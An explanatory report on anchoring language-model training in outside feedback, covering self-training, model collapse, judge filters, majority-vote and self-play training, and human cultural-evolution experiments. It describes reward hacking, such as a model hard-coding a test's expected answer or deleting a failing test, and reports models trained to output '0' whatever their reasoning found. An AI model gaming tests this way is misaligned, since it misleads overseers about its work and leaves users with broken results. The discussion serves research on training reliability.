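# Grounding language models in real-world feedback: can deployment and physical interaction anchor what self-training cannot?

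## What does it mean to anchor a language model in feedback from the world?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Language models power chatbots like ChatGPT, and they increasingly write software and operate other programs. Developers first train a model on human writing, and later on its own outputs. This second step is called self-training, and it can be done with or without a filter that selects the good outputs. Grounding a model in real-world feedback means using events outside the model to help decide which outputs were good, such as a program crashing, a customer returning with the same complaint, or a robot hand failing to grasp an object. Without such events, self-training has no way to detect the model's errors.

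### From human text to a reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes, the training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of words produces a base model.

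Nobody in this process checks whether a sentence is true. If the text says a bridge opened in 1932, training treats 1932 as the right answer, even if the writer misremembered. The world still affects the model indirectly. People look at bridges, measure them and argue about them in print, so their writing bears what Coelho Mollo and Millière call the world's "imprint". In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Rhee (2026) describes the steps involved. Things and events shape what people do, which shapes their language. That language supplies the training data, and optimization turns the data into parameters. People made any corrections along the way before training started.

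A base model treats an instruction as text to complete, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so a request for a soup recipe may produce three more requests for recipes. Developers change this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good answers. The engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this training changes the model's parameters. It adds people's knowledge of what a good answer looks like, but the model is still imitating and does not learn from its own attempts.

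In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, some procedure gives it a numerical reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how the reward is produced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model then does the scoring, so a limited number of human comparisons can be used to grade any number of new answers. Truthfulness is usually one of the norms the raters apply, so the facts can affect the score, but only as far as the raters know them. *Large Language Models* also lists a narrow population of raters among the method's limits.

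A newer approach replaces the reward model with a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to training runs that went wrong, divides the work after pretraining into three types. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form, and preference tuning teaches taste, as measured by a learned judge. In the third type, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from something like a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code on a given input and checks the result. The score can then reflect a fact about the answer, whether the code returns the right value, rather than anyone's opinion of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

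### Two senses of "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" in two senses, the older of which concerns meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed connecting the elementary symbols to the senses, through detectors that learn which features of an image reliably distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argued that ChatGPT still lacks that connection.

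Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from linguistic form, as a language model does, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to convey by it. Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns to predict the messages two castaways send each other, then cuts the cable and poses as one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but it can't advise on building a coconut catapult because it has no idea what a coconut is. The example turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models would behave. Coelho Mollo and Millière remarked in 2023 that models were already giving plausible answers to questions of that sort, though this doesn't settle whether the answers mean anything.

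A second illustration from Bender and Koller has had less attention but is more useful here. In it, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller say the code alone contains no information about what happens when a machine runs it. Colleagues objected that GitHub is full of unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller partly conceded the point, saying that a learner would have partial grounding if its developer had equipped it to interpret those tests. Unit tests are now used to compute rewards in Verma's third lane.

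The debate about meaning continues. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about it, even indirectly, and training selected them for doing so. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that models circumvent Harnad's symbol grounding problem without solving it. On this view, models rely on content that humans have already grounded, which they can't add to and can lose by hallucinating.

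The other use of "grounding" concerns error. Someone can understand what "this bridge will hold forty tonnes" means and still be mistaken, and a load test will expose the mistake when further reflection on the meaning will not. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with the truth about the world, since speakers can be wrong or lying. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further in a footnote, saying that an internal state needs the function of representing something to have meaning, and that how often it represents that thing correctly is irrelevant. Prey animals, for example, regularly register predators that are not there, because a false alarm does little harm. By the same reasoning, a model's words could be fully meaningful while its mistakes accumulated from one round of training to the next.

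Conversely, a chess program can keep improving from wins and losses alone, even if philosophers disagree about whether any number inside it refers to a bishop.

The two senses of grounding are related. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning for accuracy favours internal states that carry information about how things are, so a history of correction may be one way a state gains meaning. Ma and Narayanan (2026) use the word in both senses in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define grounding as the way symbols gain meaning, then use it for the outside feedback by which a learner tells good states from bad ones. Their point about feedback holds despite this ambiguity, and they argue that such feedback doesn't require a body. A system that only predicts has no ranking of better and worse among the things it predicts, so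 the ranking has to come from somewhere else. Whether further training improves or harms a model depends on that ranking, so from here on this report discusses grounding as correction.

### One repair, five judges

An *anchor* is a source of correction that the model in training does not control and that depends on the facts. A coin toss is not an anchor, because its result depends on nothing relevant, even though the model does not control it. What a model has already learned about bridges depends indirectly on real bridges, but it cannot correct the model because it is part of the model. A *judge* is whatever decides which outputs earn a reward or stay in the training data, and it can be the model itself, a person, a program or a measurement. Some judges pass on a lot of information about the world, and others pass on hardly any.

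Suppose an online shop has been charging some customers twice. The payment page is slow, so they press the button again, and the shop's program sends a second payment request. The owner asks a model to repair the program. The model adds the order number to every request and explains, plausibly, that the payment company will discard any request whose order number it has already seen. But this company ignores order numbers and discards a repeat only if it carries a special request key, so the repair does not work.

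A model that judges its own code repair can catch some errors by rereading, such as a misspelt variable or a line that contradicts the explanation, and checking work is often easier than producing it. But if the error came from a mistaken belief, the model will probably approve the repair, because it has only that same belief to check it against. When the outputs and the judgments both come from the model, training runs in a *closed loop*. Researchers worry that this leads to model collapse, in which models trained on model output over generations lose rare content and later quality.

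A second model, which the first does not control, might spot the error if its training data included the payment company's manual. But neither model has ever sent the company a payment, and developers train models on much the same human text. If a popular tutorial makes the mistake about order numbers, both models have probably learned from it. Their agreement is evidence that they are right only to the extent that their errors are independent.

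The owner knows what she wants, but neither model does. She may prefer losing a sale to charging anyone twice, and nothing in the code records that. She reads the explanation, finds it clear, makes one test purchase on a fast connection, sees one charge and writes back "Perfect, thanks." Her message is a *reaction*, meaning what a user says or does after seeing the model's work. The *outcome* is what the work brings about, in this case what happens to customers' money. Her thanks reflect the quality of the prose and a small part of the outcome. If she had written the same words a month later, after checking a bank statement, they would have carried far more information. A training system that logs only the words would record the two messages identically.

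The next source of feedback is the test suite, a collection of unit tests for the shop's program. It runs the repaired code and compares the output with results a programmer specified beforehand. This makes it a real anchor, and the first so far that doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's explanation is. But it covers only the cases somebody thought to write. The tests also can't bill real cards, so they run against a simulated payment company. If the programmer who built the simulation made the same mistaken assumption about order numbers, every test will pass and customers will still pay twice.

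The share of tests passed is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the owner wants. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are harmless until a model is trained to maximise them. At first, repairs that pass the tests tend to work, because the usual way to pass is to write working code. But reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score. The model could write a repair that recognises the sample order in the tests and returns the expected total for that order alone. If it were allowed to edit the files, it could delete the failing test. Either would be *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is usually worded as saying that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Verma saw this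 in a run where the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

The last way to judge the repair is to leave it in production, where real customers use it every day, for several months. This tests the belief about order numbers against the company itself. Double charges lead to refunds and angry emails, evidence that none of the other four judges could produce. But customers bear the cost of any mistakes, and the evidence arrives late and mixed up with everything else. The shop may have changed its web host or had its Christmas rush in the same months, and some customers never read their statements. Somebody also has to reduce the evidence to a number before a model can learn from it. If that number is the refund rate, it will fall when the bug is fixed, but it will also fall if the shop makes refunds harder to claim.

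So the feedback closest to the outcome is not necessarily the best for training. The tests return a result in seconds and can run thousands of times a day, while production gives one hard-to-interpret result a season. Neither would reveal that the owner, on reflection, wanted something else.

People learn from the output of earlier learners, as a self-trained model does, more often than they notice. A chemistry student learns from a textbook whose author learned from an older textbook, and hardly any of them have repeated more than a few of the experiments. Each generation can therefore inherit the mistakes of the one before. This process alone should have degraded human knowledge long ago, yet much of it has improved. What corrected the mistakes, and can a model that works with users, programs and machines be corrected in the same way?

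## What happens when a model learns from its own output?

A developer can train a language model on its own output without selecting the good parts. This uncorrected case helps show what a correction has to achieve. Simple arithmetic shows how such training affects the model's errors, and what changes once a judge decides which outputs to keep.

### Retraining without a filter

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a certain bridge opened in 1932 and a 40% chance that it opened in 1923. It writes an unlimited number of sentences about the bridge's opening, and 60% of them give the year as 1932. Its developer then trains it on these sentences. Training moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, and here the two already match, so the probabilities don't change. The same is true of every other probability in the model. If the bridge opened in 1923, the model still gives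 the correct year a 40% chance after training.

This holds only if the model samples at its own probabilities. Developers often adjust them first with a setting called *temperature* (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 this changes nothing, and below 1 it favours whatever was already likely. With T = 0.8 the power is 1.25, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.62 and 0.38.

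That is a small shift, but training on the new sentences makes 0.62 the model's own probability, and the next round starts from there. The odds on 1932 begin at 1.5 to 1, and after k rounds they are 1.5 raised to the power 1.25^k. The probabilities are about 0.78 and 0.22 after five rounds, and 0.98 and 0.02 after ten. The true date of the bridge has no effect on this process. Above T = 1, the probabilities move towards an even split instead. With unlimited samples, the change is reversible, and sampling the tenth model at a temperature of about 9.3 would restore the original 0.60 and 0.40.

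Real training sets are finite samples, which lose information. One measure of a model's diversity is the chance that two answers drawn from it at random will differ. Suppose a model writes n samples at T = 1 and its successor copies the frequencies in those samples exactly. Two answers drawn from the successor have a 1/n chance of tracing back to the same sample, which makes them identical. Otherwise they trace back to separate samples, which differ as often as two answers from the old model did. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n. With 1,000 samples per generation, expected diversity halves after about 693 generations, and with 100 samples, after about 69.

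Rare content disappears much sooner. If one answer in a thousand mentions some fact, there is a 37% chance that a batch of 1,000 answers will omit it. "Once you don't sample, then they disappear," the machine learning researcher Yarin Gal told Communications of the ACM about such rare items.

Population geneticists call the same process drift, the random loss of gene variants in small populations. Across many parallel lineages, the 60% answer would eventually take over in about 60% of them and the 40% answer in the rest, whichever was correct. A real language model doesn't copy frequencies exactly. It generalises from related sentences, which may save some rare content, and it makes new errors, which add content absent from earlier generations' output.

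### Model collapse

A team led by Ilia Shumailov, which included Gal, made the term "model collapse" famous in 2024 with a paper in *Nature*. They reported that indiscriminate training on model output caused models to fail. In a 2023 version of the paper, they had fine-tuned OPT-125M, a very small language model, on a standard collection of text and then trained a series of successors, each on its predecessor's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reread those results and found them less dramatic than their reputation suggested. The models' error in predicting real text rose, fell somewhat and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The later models also wrote things that the first model would never have produced.

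In such experiments, each generation learns only from the output of the one before, whereas on the internet, model output is added to existing human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that accumulating data in this way, instead of replacing it, prevents collapse and does not merely delay it.

Sampling arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose each generation adds n samples to a common pool that began with n human texts. Counting the human texts as the first batch, the second batch makes up half the pool when it is added, the third makes up a third, and so on, so each batch shifts the frequencies less than the last. The kth batch removes a fraction 1/(nk²) of the diversity, whereas full replacement would remove 1/n every time. The total loss from the second batch onwards is about 0.64/n, so even an endless series of accumulating generations loses less than a single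 round of replacement. Accumulation protects whatever people wrote, including their mistakes. Yunzhen Feng, another researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM, also said that naively mixing real and synthetic text can slow improvement, so that a developer needs much more data and computing power for the same performance.

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any rise in error as collapse, others only a rise without limit, and others the loss of rare content, whatever happens to the average. In one image-generation experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group read the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that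 the catastrophic versions mostly depend on developers discarding all their earlier data, which they consider unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. They are not neutral, since Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation paper. Their distinction is still sound, and the arithmetic above supports it, because average quality can hold up while the rarest content disappears.

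Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied which parts of language disappear first, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages at a temperature of 0.8, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so decay could pass between generations only through the text. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept 32% of its diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who called" disappeared early, while plain statements remained. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. By the third generation, "wringed" had replaced "wrung", but "went" survived.

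One of the study's measures scores how systematically similar meanings take similar grammatical forms. Human writing averages 0.43. The LLaMA-2 text started at 0.41, rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Anyone tracking only this score would have thought the model was improving through the third generation.

Guo and colleagues then tried discarding 30% of the passages each time. When they discarded passages at random, the score still ended at 0.33. When a separate, larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose which passages to keep, the score was still 0.48 in the tenth generation. This judge checked whether a reader could extract answers from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning, but not whether the passage was true. The experiment shows that an outside judge can preserve the structure of language, but leaves open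 whether one can preserve knowledge.

### What a judge does to the odds

How much a filter helps depends on the share of right answers it accepts, its *true-acceptance rate*, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, its *false-acceptance rate*. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right, a judge that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones keeps 270 right answers and 210 wrong ones, so 56% of what it keeps is correct.

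In general, if a share c of the answers is correct and the two rates are a and f, the judge keeps ca right answers for every (1 − c)f wrong ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the *selection odds rule*:

odds of being correct after filtering = odds before filtering × a/f

In the example, a/f is 3, so the odds go from 3:7 to 9:7. Making the judge stricter does not raise the correct share unless this ratio also rises. A judge that accepts only 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones also produces a training set that is 56% correct, but with a tenth as many answers. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the correct share unchanged, which is why random discarding did not help Guo and colleagues. A judge that accepts 80% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones would lower the correct share from 30% to 24%.

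Suppose the model is then trained to reproduce the mixture of answers that the judge kept, so the next round begins at 56% correct. If the judge's errors are independent from round to round and it still accepts correct answers at three times the rate of wrong ones, two more rounds raise the share to 79% and then 92%. Even a mediocre judge can produce a good model this way. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will keep accepting the wrong answers it accepted the first time. It then accepts everything the model writes, right or wrong, and the share stays at 56%.

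A model that judges itself is closer to the second case. The online shop's model, for instance, would approve its faulty repair as readily in the fiftieth round as in the first. Self-judging can even be worse, because the judge changes along with the model. Each round of training on accepted mistakes makes similar mistakes more probable to the model, so the false-acceptance rate can rise.

### Why self-judging works at first

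Even so, a model can learn a surprising amount from its own judgments, partly because checking an answer may be easier than producing one. Most people need a while to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once, but only a moment to confirm that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained small models on puzzles of this kind, using the model's own judgment of each attempt as the reward. About 200 steps in, the judgments became less accurate as the model began to produce wrong answers that it accepted as correct. Their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions went from above 60% to over 80% correct. This is a favourable case, because a model can contain the rules of arithmetic and needs no other information to check an answer.

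The second reason is that a single answer may not show all that a model has learned. A model might get a problem right in 45% of its attempts, while its wrong attempts scatter over dozens of different answers. A single attempt will usually fail, but the most common answer in a large batch will almost always be right. If the developer trains the model to give that answer, single attempts become as accurate as the batch's most common answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this *sharpening*, a shift of probability towards the answers the model is most certain of, by some measure of its own. Finding those answers anew for every question takes a lot of computation, so training the model to produce them directly can be worthwhile.

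Sharpening stops helping once the model's first try is as good as its best guess, and it does harm wherever the best guess is wrong. In an analysis by He and colleagues, the reward goes to the most common answer, and an idealised round of training multiplies that answer's odds by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the previous model. This is the selection odds rule again, except that the multiplier favours the most common answer whether or not it is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the attempts goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof that the most common answer's probability converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

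He and colleagues also observed this on individual problems. They trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence, and checked whether its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. It changed in three cases, not always for the better. In the other 22, the model only became more certain of its initial answer.

### Training on a majority vote

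Experiments with full training sets also show performance rising quickly and later falling. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that matched the most common answer. On two problem sets, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On a third, harder set, it kept pace for a while, but performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then declined, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

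When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs after performance fell, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward depends on how often the model's answers agree with each other, so a model that always gives the same answer receives the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has an even stranger example. A model trained by majority vote on science questions was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given strength. Its reasoning reached the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Training had taught the model to discard correct results, because every attempt ended in 0 and therefore received the full reward.

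Better engineering mostly delays this collapse. He and colleagues tried five kinds of reward derived from the model itself and tuned each one. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting lasted longer, but it collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they could find. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same sharp decline for majority voting in each of three models. It also presents a steadier method that compares answers across differently worded versions of a question, but a model that answers "0" to every question would presumably pass that test too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that consensus does not independently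 guarantee correctness.

Training a model on its own majority answers can help even when those answers are wrong, which is puzzling if voting can only strengthen what the model already prefers. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, its scores on other problems went up. They suspected that such a small set changes the model only locally. In their tests, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking.

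Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, better explain why wrong votes do so little harm. Training sums the changes computed from hundreds of problems and applies the total to the whole model. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Correct votes tend to push the model in a common direction, while the wrong votes in the five models measured were wrong in unrelated ways, so their effects largely cancelled out.

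In one experiment, researchers deliberately corrupted correct labels and compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the update from the correct labels, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the score stayed at 1, within error. When they flipped the same share by a rule that punished long correct answers and rewarded short incorrect ones, the score fell to 0.29. With 31% of labels flipped by that rule, the score was below zero, meaning the update pointed away from the correct direction.

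The selection odds rule counts only the wrong answers that get through, but it also matters whether they are wrong in the same way. Random slips in arithmetic will mostly average out, whereas a misconception that many people have written down recurs in problem after problem. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on such shared misconceptions. Voting also fell short of true answers in their own mathematics runs. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the majority answer was correct on 77.2% of test problems, up from 74.7%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. The errors also built up from step to step slightly faster than chance would predict. The runs were too short to show where that leads, but it fits the later collapses in the longer runs.

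### Self-play and a little outside help

Majority voting requires questions, and in self-play the model writes those too, with one copy setting problems and another solving them. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017 by playing against itself, but the rules of chess determined who won. R-Zero, a much-studied self-play system for language models, instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The copy that sets problems is rewarded most when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that answer.

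Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with four billion parameters. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked in round four and was clearly declining by round nine. To find out why, they trained a small model on the data from each round and measured how much harder the next round's data was for it. By round three the difference was close to zero, so the problems the system was still producing no longer contained new information.

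*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the variety of R-Zero's questions fell by almost half within 50 steps. A standard measure of variety later rose, but only because the questions had become very long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The paper's remedy, R-Few, gives the questioner up to five human-written problems as examples each time and adds some human problems with answers to the solver's training. The human data is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 items. Averaged over nine tests, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 49.9 before training and 53.7 after plain R-Zero. R-Few raised the score to 55.1 with 1% of the human data and 56.7 with 5%, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the entire collection. For a model half the size, training on the entire collection still gave a clearly higher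 score than R-Few, 54.3 to 50.7.

So a small amount of outside material can help a lot, at least over 100 training steps. The kind of material needed seems to vary. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model started from a small set of correct answers and then labelled further problems itself, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model for answering questions about geographical images levelled off after six rounds on a fixed set of questions, but went on improving when the researchers kept adding new questions without answers. A shortage of questions had limited the model before a shortage of correction did. The agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026), in contrast, search for information and write their own practice questions. They made most of their progress in about 50 steps and gained little afterwards, so access to an outside source did not by itself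 keep them improving.

Some systems that appear to learn only from their own output also rely on outside feedback. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model entirely on instructions that it wrote for itself. It beat its original version in 40.6% of comparisons. Ties counted separately, so a third would mean no change. A model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. But a separate reward model scored the answers, so the method still depended on outside judgment. Some runs also degenerated. With one reward model, the model being trained began answering most requests in Python code, whatever the user had asked for. Kuba and colleagues got steadier results by adding a second score, in which a frozen copy of the original model rated the quality of each exchange. Freezing the copy is sensible because it then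 can't drift along with the model, but it still has all the blind spots the model began with.

The usual tests of skill can also miss what self-play does to a model. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models resisted reward hacking. An eight-billion-parameter model did so in 61% of cases before R-Zero training and 34% afterwards, even though its mathematics and coding had improved. The researchers then added a larger language model as a supervisor, which commented on the tasks, reasoning and results without giving away the answers. Resistance rose to 73%, and the other skills stayed about level. With written rules but no supervisor, resistance reached only 44%. The most useful comments were based on how the answers did when a checker tested them. Because the supervisor is also a language model and could share the trained model's misconceptions, the study is better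 evidence that outside review curbs bad habits than that it corrects false beliefs.

### Would a model lock in its own mistakes?

All the runs in which performance rose and then fell used models of at most eight billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and lasted days or weeks at most. They leave open the larger question of whether models could build up knowledge over generations, as people have. One participant in a 2026 online discussion suggested that they could, with a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience and the next model learning from all of it a month later.

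Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, said that fine-tuning a model on everything it writes would only narrow it. Another participant pointed out that at temperature 1, with unlimited samples, it would do nothing, and Byrnes agreed that his claim needed a temperature below 1. He then considered a better version, in which the model thinks about a question for a while, writes up its conclusion and trains only on the conclusion. He thought that might help a little, but some of the conclusions would be wrong, training would lock them in, and the model would then reason from confident errors to further errors. In the long run he expected it to get "dumber and dumber, not smarter and smarter".

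Under the selection odds rule, thinking for longer acts as a filter that removes the mistakes further thought exposes and has a ratio of 1 for those that survive. Alone, this filtering predicts a plateau. The decline Byrnes describes also requires the judge to get worse, which happened in the majority-vote runs, where the reward kept rising as the share of correct rewards fell. It is uncertain whether this would happen to a much more capable model with better ways of checking its own conclusions. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that even then, scattered mistakes might cancel out, and that the danger lies in mistakes that many conclusions share.

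Another participant replied that collapse comes from training on output that nobody has selected or checked against the world. A model that ran experiments, gathered new data and had people review its work would produce something quite different. No one would train a schoolchild on the raw notebooks of a million graduate students, but the papers, reviews and textbooks that come out of such notebooks do teach people science. This comparison combines two kinds of improvement. Condensing notes into a textbook makes them easier to learn from, and a model can do that alone, but it may carry the mistakes over. Experiments and reviewers could remove those mistakes, but Byrnes had asked about a model without such help. The guided self-play results are modest evidence that even a small amount of it can make a large difference.

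He also mentioned a case against making the outside check too simple. Human mathematicians developed their subject over many centuries without proof assistants, the programs that now verify a proof line by line. They could find their mistakes only through one another's arguments and occasional physical tests, such as building a bridge or predicting an eclipse.

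## What kept human knowledge on course?

One argument draws a lesson for AI from human history. People learn mostly from other people, and copying adds errors, yet human knowledge still grew. So something was removing the errors, and a model that trains on its own output needs something else to do the same.

Few people who study culture think human inventiveness comes from the raw power of individual minds. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) call this idea the "myth of the heroic brain" in *What Makes Us Smart*. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews measurements of how errors build up when people copy one another. People can't see a difference in size of less than about 3%, so a toolmaker trying to copy a handaxe exactly may make it up to 3% too large or too small, and the next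 toolmaker copies the result. If every error in that range is equally likely, the typical deviation after 100 copies is about 17%. When experimenters asked chains of people to match the size of a handaxe on a screen, the sizes drifted apart about as fast as this predicts. With clay figurines, the errors ranged up to 8% for experts and 15% for everyone else.

When people retell a story in a chain, bad news survives better than good news, and details that fit a stereotype survive better than details that don't. Language models that summarise the same stories show many of the same biases. Because these errors all lean in the same direction, averaging over many retellers will not remove them.

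Knowledge can grow even while its errors go uncorrected, if people make new discoveries faster than the old ones decay. To see how much correction is needed to limit the errors, suppose that in each generation copying spoils a share e of the correct beliefs, and a share r of the wrong ones is repaired. The share of wrong beliefs then moves towards e/(e + r). With e at 1% and no repairs, only 37% of the original beliefs survive 100 generations. If r is 9%, a people that started with no wrong beliefs will never have more than 10%. Repairs can therefore be slow and patchy, as long as they outpace the copying errors. The two rates differ from subject to subject, so a people that steadily improves its bows may have no way of improving its medicine.

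### What copying preserves by itself

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied copying with no outside test. They taught volunteers an "alien" language that began as 27 random words, one for each of 27 pictures of moving coloured shapes. Each volunteer saw about half of the pictures with their words, then had to name all 27. Those answers became the next volunteer's lesson, in four chains of ten people. The volunteers didn't know they were learning from one another and were only trying to reproduce what they had seen.

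By the end of the chains, the number of different words had fallen from 27 to between two and five, and the languages had become much easier to learn. Some later volunteers reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly, including the words for pictures they had not seen in training. In one chain, "tuge" had come to mean anything that moved sideways and "poi" anything that spiralled.

Kirby and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but whenever a volunteer had used one word for several pictures, they kept only one of those pairings in the next lesson. These languages ended with 12 to 23 words, and in one of them nearly every word had separate parts for colour, shape and movement. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* concludes more generally that changes to a language last to the extent that later learners can pick them up. An invented language has no true or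 false words, so neither version could reward accuracy. Copying by itself favours whatever is easy to copy, which is also why "wrung" gave way to "wringed" in Guo and colleagues' language models.

Something similar happens when a task has a right answer that people can lose. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 3,450 people a difficult sorting puzzle and had them pass on their solutions through 12 generations in 20 populations. Some players rediscovered methods that computer scientists already knew. These complicated methods survived where people could choose whom to learn from, but elsewhere they often died out and worse methods that were easier to pass on took over. Reviewing such experiments, Derex and colleagues conclude that a culture can improve if its members selectively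 copy successful solutions. To do that, learners need some way to tell which solutions are successful.

### A wheel and a stopwatch

With physical tools, success is often obvious. A badly made bow breaks or shoots short, whatever its maker believes. Some anthropologists think such feedback let people without laboratories develop excellent bows and kayaks by keeping each accidental improvement without knowing why it helped.

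In 2019 a team led by Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, tested this idea on students in Lille. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Two things determine its speed. The wheel spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its heavier side begins high. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Students earned more if they and their successor did well. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour on the first student's last try to 146 after five students. The highest possible speed was about 154.

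The students also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so their understanding apparently had not improved even though the wheels had improved a great deal. In 14 further chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor, but this did not make the wheels any faster.

The psychologist François Osiurak recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that his team in Lyon was writing an article arguing the opposite when he read the paper. The team noticed that the test had offered a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong and could have hidden real progress. They built their own wheel and wrote a new test without that option, and this time understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment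 a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Over the first four generations the written theories got better, and better theories went with faster wheels, but scores on the original test were related to neither the theories nor the speed. They concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, since people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. Olivier Morin, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, pointed out that even the Lille students were not tinkering at random, since they had avoided settings that made both the start and the speed worse.

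In all three experiments, a measured result that students could see and copy was enough to produce better wheels. Understanding probably helped, though the experiments gave conflicting evidence about what the students understood.

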